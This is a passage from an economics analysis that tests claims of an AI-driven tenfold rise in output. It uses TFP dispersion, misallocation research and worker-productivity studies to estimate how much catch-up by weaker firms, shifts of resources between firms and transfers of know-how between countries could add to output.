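The argument is strong for products that start from almost nothing. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years. But that isn't a tenfold increase in everything people buy today. Robots would also become cheaper as factories made more of them, and cars would become more expensive.

Redirection helps much less with electricity. Binder found that letting the model's planner postpone people's purchases of durable goods, such as cars, made almost no difference, because these goods are less than 2 percent of consumption. Dismantling existing buildings and machines to reuse their parts saved a few months at most. Most of that capital is in use or, like housing, of little help in building factories.

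New products also have their own bottlenecks. Strong magnets for motors often contain dysprosium, a metal that occurs mixed with other rare earths in fixed proportions. To get one ton of dysprosium, a producer may have to mine and process 50 to 100 tons of those other elements. Motors can use magnets without dysprosium, but these magnets are weaker and the motors perform worse.

### Limits by sector

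The table gives the main limits in each sector. Sectors are ranked roughly from those where better management could add the most output to those where physical limits matter most. The ranking is a judgement, and individual firms will differ. A lack of customer orders counts as an institutional limit here because it depends on markets rather than machines.

| Sector | Managerial | Institutional | Physical |
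|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Wrong diagnoses, poor scheduling | Licences, narrow job categories | Spare parts |
| Shops and other services | Staff on duty at the wrong times | Opening hours, too few customers | Floor space |
| Light manufacturing | Stoppages, slow running, waste | Too few orders, agreements on shifts | The slowest machine, supply of materials |
| Construction | Late deliveries, tasks in the wrong order | Permits, limits on night work | Materials, cranes, time for concrete to harden |
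| Mining | Machines waiting for repairs or drivers | Work rules, permits for new mines | Ore quality, crushing and hauling equipment |
| Chemicals | Poor process settings, wasted heat | Permits for new plants | Size of reactors, raw materials |
| Cement | Poor control of the kiln | Building standards | Type of kiln, heat needed to make clinker |
| Steel | Poor scheduling and maintenance | Slow closure of weak mills | Type of furnace, supply of scrap, energy |
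| Electricity | Badly timed maintenance | Permits, grid connections | Large amounts of equipment per unit of power |
| Aluminium | Small losses in the smelter | Access to cheap power | Electricity per ton |

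## How much would output rise if weaker firms caught up?

US manufacturing output would rise by about 52 percent if every factory below the 90th percentile of TFP in its industry reached that level. If those factories closed only 30 percent of the gap, output would rise by about 12 percent. These figures assume that each factory keeps the workers, machines and materials it has now. The gains could be much larger if factories also had more materials, but those larger gains would depend on mines, furnaces and power stations that take years to build.

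### From the spread to a gain in output

The calculation needs one number from the data, the spread of TFP within industries. Weighting plants by the inputs they use, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the log gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles was 0.489 in 2021. This weighting is appropriate because the same percentage improvement adds more output at a factory with a thousand workers than at a workshop with ten.

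Suppose the logarithm of TFP follows a bell curve. The 75th and 25th percentiles of a bell curve are 1.349 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation, *s*, is 0.489 ÷ 1.349, or about 0.36. Now set a target *z* standard deviations above the middle of the curve, and raise every plant below the target up to it. Plants already above it stay as they are, and no labour, capital or materials move between plants, which would be a separate source of gain. Total output then rises by a factor of:

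Φ(*z*) × exp(*zs* − *s*²/2) + 1 − Φ(*z* − *s*)

Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

Take the 90th percentile as the target, so *z* is 1.28, and imagine an industry that bakes 100 million loaves a year.

Φ(*z*) is the share of the industry's inputs in plants below the target, which is 90 percent.

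exp(*zs* − *s*²/2) is the target level of TFP divided by the industry's present average. A plant at the 90th percentile is 1.59 times as productive as one in the middle. But the average is about 7 percent higher than the middle, because the best plants are further above the middle than the worst are below it. The *s*²/2 corrects for this and brings the ratio down to 1.49.

Plants already above the target have only 10 percent of the inputs but produce 18 percent of present output. The formula for that output share is 1 − Φ(*z* − *s*).

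The weaker plants therefore bake 82 million loaves before they catch up. Afterwards they bake 0.90 × 1.49 × 100 million, or 134 million. The best plants still bake 18 million, so the total is 152 million.

Most plants would probably not get all the way. If each one closes a fraction *c* of its log distance to the target, the first part of the formula becomes:

Φ(*z* − (1 − *c*)*s*) × exp(*czs* − (1 − (1 − *c*)²)*s*²/2)

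Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen attribute about 30 percent of TFP gaps to management, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the value of *c* that better management could achieve.

| Level that weaker plants move towards | Rise in output if they reach it | Rise if they close 30 percent of the log gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 11% | 3% |
| 75th percentile | 27% | 7% |
| 90th percentile | 52% | 12% |
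| Two standard deviations above the middle (about the 98th percentile) | 94% | 20% |

Bringing every below-average plant up to the middle of its industry would add only 11 of the 52 percentage points. The other 41 would come from making ordinary plants excellent, which is harder for an adviser than fixing obvious mistakes.

US labour productivity grows 2.1 percent a year over the long run. At that rate, a 12 percent gain would take between five and six years, and a 52 percent gain would take about twenty. Even the most ambitious row, which uses Davidson and Hadshar's own target of two standard deviations, is well below their factor of about 3x for better-run organisations.

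### What happens if materials can grow too

The official TFP statistics count materials and energy as inputs, as Cunningham, Foster and colleagues explain in *Dispersion in Dispersion* (2022). A 52 percent rise in TFP therefore means 52 percent more output from the same materials, energy, workers and machines.

If plants can get more materials, output rises further. Suppose materials make up half of gross output. A 12 percent rise in TFP first raises output by 12 percent. The extra sales pay for 12 percent more materials, which raise output by about another 6 percent. This repeats in smaller and smaller rounds, and the total rise in output is about 25 percent.

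In general, let *g* be the factor by which TFP rises, *m* the share of materials and *q* the factor by which output rises. With labour and capital fixed, and materials growing in step with output:

*q* = *g* × *q*^*m*, so *q* = *g*^(1/(1 − *m*))

When *m* is a half, the exponent is 2, so gross output rises by the square of the factor by which TFP rises. Materials remain half of gross output, so value added rises by the same factor as gross output.

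| Scenario | Gross output with the same materials | Gross output and value added if materials grow with output |
|---|---|---|
| Plants close 30 percent of the gap to the 90th percentile | × 1.12 | × 1.25 |
| Plants reach the 75th percentile | × 1.27 | × 1.6 |
| Plants reach the 90th percentile | × 1.52 | × 2.3 |
| Plants reach two standard deviations above the middle | × 1.94 | × 3.8 |

The result is sensitive to materials' share of gross output. With a share of 40 percent, 1.52 would become 2.0, and with 60 percent it would become 2.8.

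By this arithmetic, manufacturing could reach Davidson and Hadshar's 3x, but only if every plant below about the 95th percentile rises to that level and factories get three times as much material. The last column assumes that materials grow by the same factor as output. Much of that material would come from other factories that were also catching up. But the supply chain starts with mines, farms, wells and power stations, and in September 2026 American producers of crude materials had only enough spare capacity to raise output by 19 percent.

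If factories reached the 90th percentile and received 19 percent more materials, the same equation gives gross output of 1.52 × √1.19, or 1.66 times its present level, instead of 2.3 times.

Even that may be too generous, because the equation assumes that a plant can make up for scarce materials by working better. It can do so only while it has waste to cut. A bakery that throws away 6 percent of its loaves can't sell 52 percent more bread from the same flour. With 19 percent more flour, it could sell at most about 27 percent more. The rest of its productivity gain would show up as shorter working hours and less use of its ovens.

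### How much the result depends on the data

The 52 percent figure comes from one estimate of the spread. The table shows the result for other estimates, with the 90th percentile still the target and the other inputs unchanged.

| Estimate of the spread | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Industry with the 10th narrowest gap of 86 | 29% |
| Average industry, with a correction for measurement error | 32% |
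| Average industry, weighted by inputs (main estimate) | 52% |
| Average industry, every plant counted equally | 57% |
| Average industry, with a correction for filled-in survey answers | 65% |
| Industry with the 10th widest gap of 86 | 70% |
| Bell curve fitted to a 90–10 ratio of 4 | 78% |

The correction for measurement error comes from *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2021), which detects errors by following plants over time. Suppose a plant earns $10 million but its records show $15 million. If it expands by 10 percent, its true revenue rises by $1 million, but that same $1 million raises its recorded revenue by only about 7 percent. When recorded revenue responds this weakly to growth in inputs, the plant's productivity is probably overstated.

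Bils and colleagues found that correcting for such errors reduced the potential gain from moving inputs between plants by 60 percent in the United States but only 20 percent in India. These gains are roughly proportional to the square of the spread, so a 60 percent cut corresponds to a spread about 37 percent narrower. If errors inflate the spread of TFP to the same degree, the gain from catching up to the 90th percentile falls from 52 to 32 percent.

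Other problems in the data make the spread look narrower than it is. When White and colleagues filled in missing survey answers more realistically, the interquartile log gap widened by at least 0.12. Adding 0.12 to the 2021 figure raises the gain to 65 percent.

The bell curve is also an approximation, and it fits badly at the top. On a bell curve, the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles would be about a quarter smaller than the gap between the 75th and 25th. Cunningham and colleagues found that it is larger in the TFP data. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that manufacturers at the 90th percentile were four times as productive as those at the 10th in 2019. This figure appears to refer to TFP, for which the bell curve in the main estimate implies a ratio of only 2.5. The last row of the table uses a bell curve fitted to a ratio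 of 4.

The data suggest that output would rise by roughly 30 to 80 percent if weaker firms reached the 90th percentile, but the high end is less reliable. The extreme plants that widen the spread are the most likely to have made a mistake on the form or to make a different product from the plants they are compared with. The National Academies puts the 90–10 productivity ratio in the semiconductor industry at 14, and it is hard to believe that good advice could make a chip factory fourteen times as productive.

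### Choosing firms that others could copy

The productivity of firms at a given percentile is a useful target only if ordinary firms could do what those firms do. In the McKinsey Global Institute's *The power of one*, a 2025 study of 8,300 large firms in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, the most productive firms in the retail sample include online platforms that sell computer games. A game download needs no shelves, lorries or checkout staff, so no amount of coaching would let a supermarket match these platforms' sales per worker without changing what it sells.

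A more cautious assumption is that plants catch up only to moderately better rivals, which are more likely to use similar equipment and serve similar customers. If each quarter of US manufacturing, ranked by TFP and weighted by inputs, matched the average of the quarter above it, the bell curve implies a 23 percent rise in output.

### Whether anyone would buy the extra goods

Part of the measured gap reflects demand, because productivity estimates based on revenue can mix demand with technical efficiency, as Foster, Grim and colleagues note in *Firm-Level Dispersion in Productivity*. A bakery next to a railway station may outsell an equally well-run bakery on a side street, and an adviser can't give the second bakery the same location. If half of each plant's log distance to the 90th percentile came from advantages like this, closing the other half would raise output by 22 percent instead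 of 52.

Factories would also have to sell the extra goods. Suppose prices fall in line with costs, so a 52 percent rise in TFP cuts prices by about a third. If sales grow by 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, customers buy all the extra goods. If sales grow by only 0.5 percent for each 1 percent fall, they rise by 23 percent in total, and factories need 19 percent fewer workers, machines and materials than before.

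In the second case, the workers and machines could still add to output by making something else, but only if other industries hire the workers and find a use for the machines. Some equipment, such as a packing line for biscuits, has few other uses. Exports could help a single country sell more, but they would help much less if factories everywhere caught up at the same time.

Davidson and Hadshar consider a period when demand for robots and new factories would be enormous. Makers of machinery and metal parts could then probably sell everything they produced. Bakeries and clothing factories would still be limited by how much people can eat and wear, unless these firms switched to other products.

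### From factories to services

Most people in rich countries don't work in factories. In the United Kingdom, manufacturing's share of employment fell from 17 percent in 1990 to 7 percent, according to *Productivity puzzles*, a 2017 speech by Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist. If manufacturing's share of output were also 7 percent, a 52 percent rise in factory output would add less than 4 percent to total output.

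The economy-wide result therefore depends mainly on services, where the gaps look large but are harder to interpret. For US stores, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has data on sales per hour but not TFP. Putting the average interquartile ratio of about 2.5 into the formula would imply that retail sales could almost double if every store reached the 90th percentile.

That answer makes little sense. People wouldn't buy twice as much food just because supermarkets were better run. Sales also include the value of goods that factories made, so the calculation would count part of the factories' gain twice. Better-run shops could sell the same goods with fewer hours of work. This would free workers for other jobs, which is a real benefit but not a doubling of output.

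Some services may have more to gain. The National Academies lists health care, transport, construction, government, and hotels and restaurants as American industries with below-average productivity growth from 2005 to 2019. Together they accounted for about 37 percent of hours worked but less than a quarter of output. Better scheduling could help many of them, and a hospital with a waiting list has unmet demand. But nobody has TFP data for hospitals or restaurants comparable to the figures for factories, so any estimate of their gains would be a guess.

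### Estimates for whole economies

Haldane's speech gives one of the few published estimates of how much catch-up could add to a whole economy. He divided British firms into quarters by productivity and estimated that if each of the lower three matched the quarter above it, UK productivity would rise by about 13 percent, reaching 90 to 95 percent of German and French levels. He called this "ambitious but achievable".

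Haldane's figure is smaller than the 23 percent that the same experiment gives for US manufacturing. The two are not strictly comparable, because his figure covers the whole economy and uses value added per worker. He also ranks firms instead of inputs, so if many of the weakest British firms are small, raising their productivity adds little to the national total.

Haldane suspected that many firms didn't know how far behind they were, "for the same reason most car-owners believe they are above-average drivers". He supported plans for an app that would let a company compare its productivity with that of similar firms. He was also working on a virtual environment where companies could try out changes to their business before making them. AI could now provide both more cheaply and in more detail.

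The Bank of England also estimated that firms with management quality one standard deviation higher are about 10 percent more productive. On that estimate, better management alone could produce Haldane's 13 percent gain only if the average firm improved by about 1.3 standard deviations, which would move a firm from the middle of the ranking to about the 90th percentile.

Schneider (2018), in *The UK's productivity puzzle is in the top tail of the distribution*, found that the slowdown in British productivity growth after the 2008 financial crisis came entirely from the more productive firms. Output per hour grew by about 2 percent a year before the crisis and only 0.5 percent a year afterwards. The finding challenges Haldane's related claim that weak growth was largely due to a "long tail" of poor firms.

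This is consistent with the 13 percent figure, because weak firms can hold down the level of productivity without being the reason its growth slowed. But catch-up by weak firms would not fix whatever went wrong among the strong ones. Without any special effort to help weak firms, the country would gain 13 percent in about six years at the growth rate before the crisis, or in about 25 years at the later rate.

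The McKinsey Global Institute's *Can long-term global growth be saved?* gives a larger estimate, summarising a 2015 study of 20 large economies that produce 80 percent of the world's output. Case studies of farming, carmaking, food processing, health care and retailing suggested that productivity could grow by as much as 4 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent over the previous half-century. About three-quarters of the potential would come from wider use of existing practices. Sharpe (2016), reviewing the study in *Productivity to the Rescue*, described its target as a decade of growth at 4 percent, which McKinsey considered feasible but "extremely challenging".

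If three-quarters of that growth came from catch-up, catch-up alone would raise productivity by about 34 percent over ten years. Some of this would have happened anyway, because farms and factories were already copying better methods. Total growth of 4 percent a year would leave productivity about 24 percent higher after ten years than growth at the old rate.

McKinsey also counts buying better equipment as catch-up, along with better management. It treats a farm in a poor country that buys its first tractor as adopting an existing best practice, and it expects businesses to upgrade their equipment "aggressively". Part of the gain it estimates would therefore come from new equipment rather than from firms learning to use what they already have as well as the best firms do.

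A decade later, *The power of one* gave a less hopeful picture of catch-up. It examined 8,300 firms in retail, travel and logistics, computers and electronics, and vehicles and aircraft from 2011 to 2019. Fewer than 100 of them accounted for about two-thirds of the productivity gains. Among nine groups of industries with fast productivity growth, weaker firms were closing the gap in four, while the leaders were pulling further ahead in the other five.

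In case studies, these firms rarely succeeded mainly by cutting costs or becoming more efficient. More often they had found new products, better customers or a business model they could expand. The McKinsey Global Institute measured value added per worker, so a firm could score well on this measure by charging more for a better product without producing more. Its sample also left out small businesses, where an adviser might have the most basic improvements to offer.

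The two McKinsey studies are compatible, since the first estimates how much firms could gain by copying existing methods and the second records how growth happened over eight years. The difference between them suggests that firms missed most of the gains available from catching up. AI could change that if firms lacked good advice, but it could help much less if they lacked customers, capital or a reason to change.

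### Why task-based forecasts give much smaller numbers

Economists often forecast AI's effect on growth by adding up the tasks it could make cheaper. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares many of these forecasts. The best known, by Daron Acemoglu in 2024, assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average saving of 27 percent of labour costs on each, and allowing for labour being only part of total costs, TFP rises by at most 0.71 percent over the decade. This calculation would give the same answer if every firm in an industry were equally productive, whereas the catch-up formula would give a gain of zero. A factory that fixes its stoppages on an AI's advice also catches up without automating any task. Acemoglu's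 figure includes a judgement about how fast firms will adopt AI, while the catch-up estimate of 52 percent has no date. His forecast is out of date because its inputs describe AI as it was in 2023, but updating them would not make it a measure of catch-up. Adding the two kinds of estimate together would be a mistake, because software that does a weak firm's scheduling might both save labour on a task and bring the firm closer to its rivals, and that gain would be counted twice.

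## How much would output rise if resources and know-how moved between firms and countries?

A country can also produce more without any of its firms improving, by moving workers and machines to the firms where they add the most. The best-known estimates for China and India put the gain in manufacturing TFP at 30 to 60 percent. Later research attributes part of that gain to errors in the data, and a study of builders in Ecuador found almost no gain. Know-how can also move between countries. In a mostly European sample, know-how accounts for about a third of the differences in output per worker.

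### Ten bakers in two bakeries

Bakery A and Bakery B have the same ovens and five bakers each, but A bakes 400 loaves a day and B bakes 600. Suppose the bakers can move between bakeries but the ovens can't. Suppose each bakery's output is proportional to the square root of its number of bakers, so each extra baker adds less than the one before.

| Bakers at A | Bakers at B | Loaves from A | Loaves from B | Total |
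|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 6 | 358 | 657 | 1,015 |
| 3 | 7 | 310 | 710 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 8 | 253 | 759 | 1,012 |

When the first baker moves from Bakery A to Bakery B, A makes 42 fewer loaves and B makes 57 more, so total output rises by 15 even though neither bakery's know-how has improved. A second move adds 5 more. A third would reduce the total, because Bakery B's ovens are getting crowded. Moving bakers stops raising output once the marginal product, the output that one more worker would add, is about equal in both bakeries.

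If the ovens could move too, and Bakery B ran just as well at twice the size, B could take over all of A's resources and bake 1,200 loaves. The two bakeries would also bake 1,200 in total if A copied B's methods instead. In a case like this, a country can't add the gain from moving resources to the gain from catch-up, because either change closes the productivity gap that both gains come from.

### Estimates for China and India

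Real firms sell different products, so a growing firm has to cut its price to find more customers. Economists therefore compare marginal revenue products, meaning the revenue that one more worker or one more dollar of capital would bring in. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, imagine two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays high rates to informal lenders. If the rates are 5 and 25 percent, each firm invests until another dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the interest on it. Moving $100 of capital from the connected firm to the other would reduce the first firm's output by $5 a year and raise the second's by $25.

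Regulation can have the same effect. Hsieh and Klenow cite a 1998 McKinsey study of Brazil, where labour rules made workers more expensive for supermarkets than for informal shops. The informal shops kept a large share of the market despite their low productivity.

Surveys don't record marginal products. Hsieh and Klenow assume that all firms in an industry combine labour and capital in the same way, which makes marginal revenue products proportional to average revenue per worker and per unit of capital. High revenue TFP is then a sign that obstacles keep a firm too small, and low revenue TFP is a sign that subsidies keep it too large. If efficiency and revenue TFP both follow bell curves in logarithms, the possible gain is:

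log gain in TFP = (*σ* ÷ 2) × variance of log revenue TFP

Here *σ* measures how readily customers switch between firms' products, and Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3. In the United States in 1997, the plant at the 90th percentile had 3.3 times the revenue TFP of the plant at the 10th. On a bell curve, that ratio implies a variance of about 0.22 and a gain of about 39 percent. Their full calculation, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gives 43 percent.

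The data cover about 40,000 Indian plants a year, between 100,000 and 200,000 Chinese firms, and more than 160,000 US plants.

| | China, 1998–2005 | India, 1987–1994 | United States, 1977–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 ratio of revenue TFP, latest year | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| TFP gain if marginal revenue products were equal within each industry | 86–115% | 100–128% | 30–43% |
| TFP gain from reaching US efficiency | 30–50% | 40–60% | – |
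| Share of the TFP gap with the United States | 49% | 35% | – |

Using the same method for every country gives a US ratio of 3.3, which is much closer to India's ratio than Syverson's 1.92 is.

Hsieh and Klenow use the United States as a benchmark because measurement errors and costs missing from their model create apparent gaps there too. India's potential gain in 1994 was 128 percent, but dividing by the US figure (2.28 ÷ 1.43) reduces it to about 59 percent. Higher TFP would also attract investment, so Indian manufacturing output could eventually rise by 153 percent, though building the new factories and machines would take years.

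The result depends heavily on *σ*, which measures how easily customers switch between firms' products. Raising *σ* to 5 increases the estimated gain from full equalisation in China in 2005 from 87 to 184 percent.

China's allocation improved in these years, adding about 2 percent a year to manufacturing TFP, perhaps a third of its total TFP growth. At that pace, gaining the 30 percent that remained in 2005 would take about 13 years. In India, allocation seems to have worsened between 1987 and 1994, even though many reforms began in the late 1980s.

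The efficient plan would also shrink many plants in both countries by half or more. This would be the most common outcome among small plants as well as large ones.

### Which gaps are real?

Bad data inflate these estimates. Bils and colleagues' method for detecting plants whose productivity is overstated reduced the estimated gain from full equalisation from 111 to 89 percent in India and from 123 to 49 percent in the United States. Before the correction, US manufacturing appeared to allocate its resources much worse than Indian manufacturing after 2003, which is hard to believe. After the correction, the United States had an average advantage of about 25 percent. This is well below Hsieh and Klenow's 40 to 60 percent, although the two studies also cover different years and measure output differently.

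Even the corrected US figure may be too high. Bils and colleagues tested their method on simulated plants that resembled US manufacturing in 2006–2013. The method attributed 24 percent of the variance in revenue TFP to real obstacles, but the true share in the simulation was 1.5 percent.

Data cleaning makes an even bigger difference. Rotemberg and White calculated US manufacturing output as a share of its potential. The share was about 5 times higher in the Census Bureau's edited data than in plants' original answers for 2002 and 2007, and about 50 times higher for 2012. They don't believe that American factories waste as much as the original answers imply, but the size of the effect casts more doubt on comparisons with India's nearly raw data.

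Other gaps are real but not worth closing. Suppose a hotel opens next to Bakery B and starts buying its bread. Another oven would earn more at Bakery B than at Bakery A, but moving one takes months, and by then the hotel may have found another supplier. In *Dynamic Inputs and Resource (Mis)Allocation*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker studied data from 40 countries and found wider gaps in the marginal revenue product of capital in industries where productivity is more volatile. A standard model in which investment is costly to adjust explained 80 to 90 percent of the variation in these gaps across industries and countries.

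That result concerns why the gaps are wider in some places than in others. *The Sources of Capital Misallocation* (David and Venkateswaran, 2019) instead breaks down the gap among Chinese manufacturers. Adjustment costs and uncertainty explain only a modest part of it, and most comes from lasting differences between firms and from factors linked to a firm's productivity. Poor access to credit could produce such a pattern, but it can't fully explain the gaps everywhere. Klenow (2022) notes that in US manufacturing, much of the variation in value added per unit of capital is between plants of the same firm, and a firm can move money between its plants without a bank loan.

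The most direct test of Hsieh and Klenow's main assumption comes from Ecuador, where the government awards some construction contracts by lottery. *Misallocation in Firm Production* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) follows about 9,000 firms through more than 18,000 of these lotteries. Winners expand because of luck, so researchers can use the changes in their sales and costs to measure what extra inputs produce, without assuming that all firms work in the same way.

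Winners got similar returns from an extra dollar of inputs, averaging about $1.13 with a standard deviation of about 12 cents. If resources had been badly allocated, those returns would have differed much more. Carrillo and colleagues put the total loss at 1.6 percent of output, of which 1.0 percentage point came from having inputs in the wrong firms. When they assumed instead that doubling a firm's inputs always doubles its output, they estimated a loss of 66 percent from the same data.

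This is strong evidence that the usual method can exaggerate the gains from moving resources between firms, but resources may move more easily in construction than in other industries. A builder can hire a crew for one job and let it go afterwards, which a steelworks can't do with a furnace. The study also can't measure the output lost because some good builders never managed to start a firm.

An experiment with very small businesses in Sri Lanka found a larger loss. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, researchers used randomly assigned grants to estimate how much the return on extra capital differs between businesses. They estimated that moving the existing capital to its best uses would raise the businesses' total output by 22 percent.

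For Indian manufacturing, a gain of about 25 percent is therefore easier to defend than a doubling. For the United States, the evidence doesn't rule out a gain close to zero.

### Taking know-how to poorer countries

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate could be too low for poor countries, because it starts from gaps between workers and firms within one country. A company could, for example, hire low-paid workers in India and have AI direct them as well as the world's best managers would. If skill and management were all these workers lacked, each could produce several times as much. Shulman uses the same reasoning to estimate a five- or tenfold rise.

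Economists have already modelled a similar change without AI, in which managers from rich countries take control of firms in poorer ones. In *Foreign Know-How, Firm Control, and the Income of Developing Countries*, Burstein and Monge-Naranjo (2009) estimated that if developing countries removed all policy barriers to foreign control, their output would rise by 12 percent on average, with wide variation between countries. Welfare would rise by only 5 percent. One likely reason is that foreign owners would take part of the extra income as profit, and a foreign AI company could do the same through its fees.

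In that model, a manager who goes to one country can't also work in another, so know-how stays scarce. An AI system could direct factories in many countries at once if it had enough computing power, so the 12 percent is probably too low an upper limit for AI.

Alviarez, Cravino and Ramondo (2020), in *Firm-Embedded Productivity and Cross-Country Income Differences*, drop this restriction and allow a multinational to use the same know-how everywhere. They separate what firms can carry across borders, such as blueprints and management practices, from what stays in a country, such as infrastructure and institutions. Their method compares the market share of the same multinational in different countries:

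market share = the firm's know-how ÷ the combined know-how of all firms in that country

In Alviarez and colleagues' model, bad roads slow down every firm in a country equally, so they don't change market shares. If a supermarket chain has 5 percent of the market in one country and 20 percent in another, its rivals in the second country must be weaker. They found that multinationals' market shares were about four times larger in developing countries than in rich ones.

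They calculate from these shares that transferable know-how accounts for about a third of the variance in output per worker between countries. Matching the know-how of firms in France would raise output per worker by about 22 percent in the average country in their sample.

A lack of know-how holds some countries back more than others. Know-how explains three-quarters of Italy's lead over Greece. But Greece produces about 65 percent more per worker than Bulgaria even though their firms have similar know-how, so Greek management methods would do little for Bulgaria.

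Suppose a much poorer country's output per worker is a tenth of the American level, and know-how accounts for a third of the gap in logarithms. Closing that third would multiply the country's output per worker by the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. American workers would still produce about 4.6 times as much. This is a rough calculation that goes beyond the evidence, since the sample consists mainly of European countries and contains none of the poorest.

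The true share could be higher. If multinationals find it harder to use their methods in poor countries, the calculation understates the know-how gap. Alviarez and colleagues also count the quality of a country's workers as tied to the country, but step-by-step instructions from AI might make up for some missing schooling or experience.

AI know-how alone may not close the gap between countries, since Indian cotton mills in 1910 needed more workers per machine than British mills even with British machines and managers. An AI-run factory in a poor country would also need reliable electricity and a port that can handle its exports. If courts don't enforce contracts, the company may not risk paying a supplier in advance, even if the AI's production plan is good.

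AI might still reach firms that foreign managers don't. Alviarez and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the differences in know-how between countries to domestic firms and 12 percent to the local branches of multinationals. Those domestic firms may not learn enough just from having a foreign competitor nearby. In a model by Monge-Naranjo (2019), opening a country to foreign firms leads to full catch-up only if ideas spread mainly through market transactions, rather than as a free side effect of contact. Buying advice directly from an AI would be such a transaction.

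### Which barriers could AI lower?

AI could help most where a good firm stays small because its managers have no time to run a larger one, as in the Indian weaving firms. Software that tracks inventory, defects and machine stoppages could let the best managers run more plants. AI could also train new workers faster, making it cheaper to move a baker from Bakery A to Bakery B.

Banks misallocate credit partly because they lack information. A bank that can't tell a good small firm from a bad one may refuse both or demand property as security. AI could assess thousands of small borrowers cheaply from their sales records. But it wouldn't help when a bank knows which firm is better and lends to the other for political reasons. Hsieh and Klenow found that state-owned plants in China had 41 percent lower revenue TFP than private domestic ones, a pattern consistent with subsidies keeping them open.

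Gorodnichenko, Revoltella and colleagues (2018), in *Resource Misallocation in European Firms*, estimate that removing distortions across the European Union could raise productivity by 40 percent or more. The marginal revenue product of labour differs more between EU countries than between industries, and they suggest that national rules and language barriers may be important reasons. AI translation can help a Polish engineer work in Portugal, but only the Portuguese authorities can recognise her licence. Gorodnichenko and colleagues also warn that some of the measured differences reflect sensible choices by firms, such as paying more for better workers, and that removing these would bring no gain.

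Moving land to better farmers depends even more on the law. If a farmer has no legal title and can't sell or rent out a field, a more productive neighbor can't take it over, whatever an AI recommends. Officials who protect a failing plant to save its jobs may already know that its workers would produce more elsewhere. Better advice could help them plan retraining or compensation, but someone would still have to fund those programs.

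Investors could also buy a weak firm and run it with AI, which would change who controls the firm without moving its workers. The owner would have to be willing to sell and, if the buyer is foreign, the government would have to allow the sale.

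## Do the gains multiply to a tenfold rise in output?

The gains probably won't multiply to a tenfold rise within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar multiply a factor of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for extra workers. But the first two factors overlap, and extra labour adds less and less to output when the equipment stays the same. With both problems taken into account, their targets would raise US manufacturing output about sevenfold, and factories would need seven times as much material. More moderate assumptions would raise output by a factor of about 2.4.

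### Better-run firms

Davidson and Hadshar don't show how they calculated that a rise of two standard deviations would make a firm 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, but two of the three papers they link reproduce the ends of that range. On a bell curve, the 90th and 10th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so a rise of two standard deviations covers 78 percent of the log gap between them:

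gain = (90–10 ratio)^0.78

| Source of the ratio | Measure | 90–10 ratio | Gain from two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | TFP | 1.92 | 1.7x |
| Syverson, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues | Output per hour | about 4 | about 3x |
| McKinsey Global Institute | Output per hour | 5.4 | 3.7x |

The high end comes from the McKinsey Global Institute's *Rekindling US productivity for a new era* (2023), which measures US productivity by output per hour. Its ratio therefore includes differences in equipment and materials. The report also covers extreme cases such as semiconductors, where the leading firms are 38 times as productive as the weakest. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because equipment would improve slowly, but the figures they start with still include differences in equipment.

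Syverson's two ratios come from the same research on US factories, but only the ratio for output per hour supports Davidson and Hadshar's 3x. Even the wider official TFP gaps for 2021 give only 2.2x.

If a firm can use more materials as its output grows, a 1.7-fold gain in total factor productivity (TFP) could still let it produce about 2.8 times as much with the same equipment. But an economy as a whole would have to produce those extra materials first.

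### Better individual workers

The US wage range of $13 to $26 an hour is weak evidence for a factor of 2, because it compares the highest-paid labourers with the lowest-paid. If the average labourer earns about $19.50, the highest-paid earn only a third more than average. Some of that difference may also reflect local living costs.

The two studies of output within firms are better evidence. In the first, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1983 study of mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of workers' output was about 20 percent of the mean. A worker three standard deviations above the mean would therefore produce 1.6 times as much as the average worker.

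The second comes from a British retailer's warehouse. In *It does not matter how hard you work*, Sheveleva, Jones and Harris (2023) analysed 2.6 million records of 540 workers moving about 26,000 kinds of product from deliveries into storage. The average worker was 4.6 times as fast with a product that was easy to unpack as with a hard one. The product explained over half of the variation in speed, while differences between workers explained only about 12 percent.

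After adjusting for the products, Sheveleva and colleagues found a standard deviation between workers of 0.22 in logarithms, so workers three standard deviations apart differ by a factor of 1.9. AI can't make an awkward product easy to unpack, but it could choose which worker unpacks it. That choice may matter, because they also found signs that workers differ in which products they handle best.

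Workers' output varies more in complex jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, estimate that the standard deviation of output in non-sales jobs is 19 percent of the mean for simple jobs, 32 percent for moderately complex ones and 48 percent for the most complex. The table uses a bell curve to show how much more workers at two levels produce than an average worker.

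| Type of work | 90th percentile | Three standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simple jobs | 1.2x | 1.6x |
| British warehouse | 1.3x | 1.9x |
| Moderately complex jobs | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| Most complex jobs | 1.6x | 2.4x |

The very best manual workers, about one in 700, therefore produce roughly twice as much as the average worker. But it's doubtful that AI could bring the average worker up to their level. AI can suggest a better sequence of movements, but it can't provide another person's strength or dexterity. Lack of incentive doesn't seem to explain the warehouse differences, since the retailer already paid bonuses for output above a threshold.

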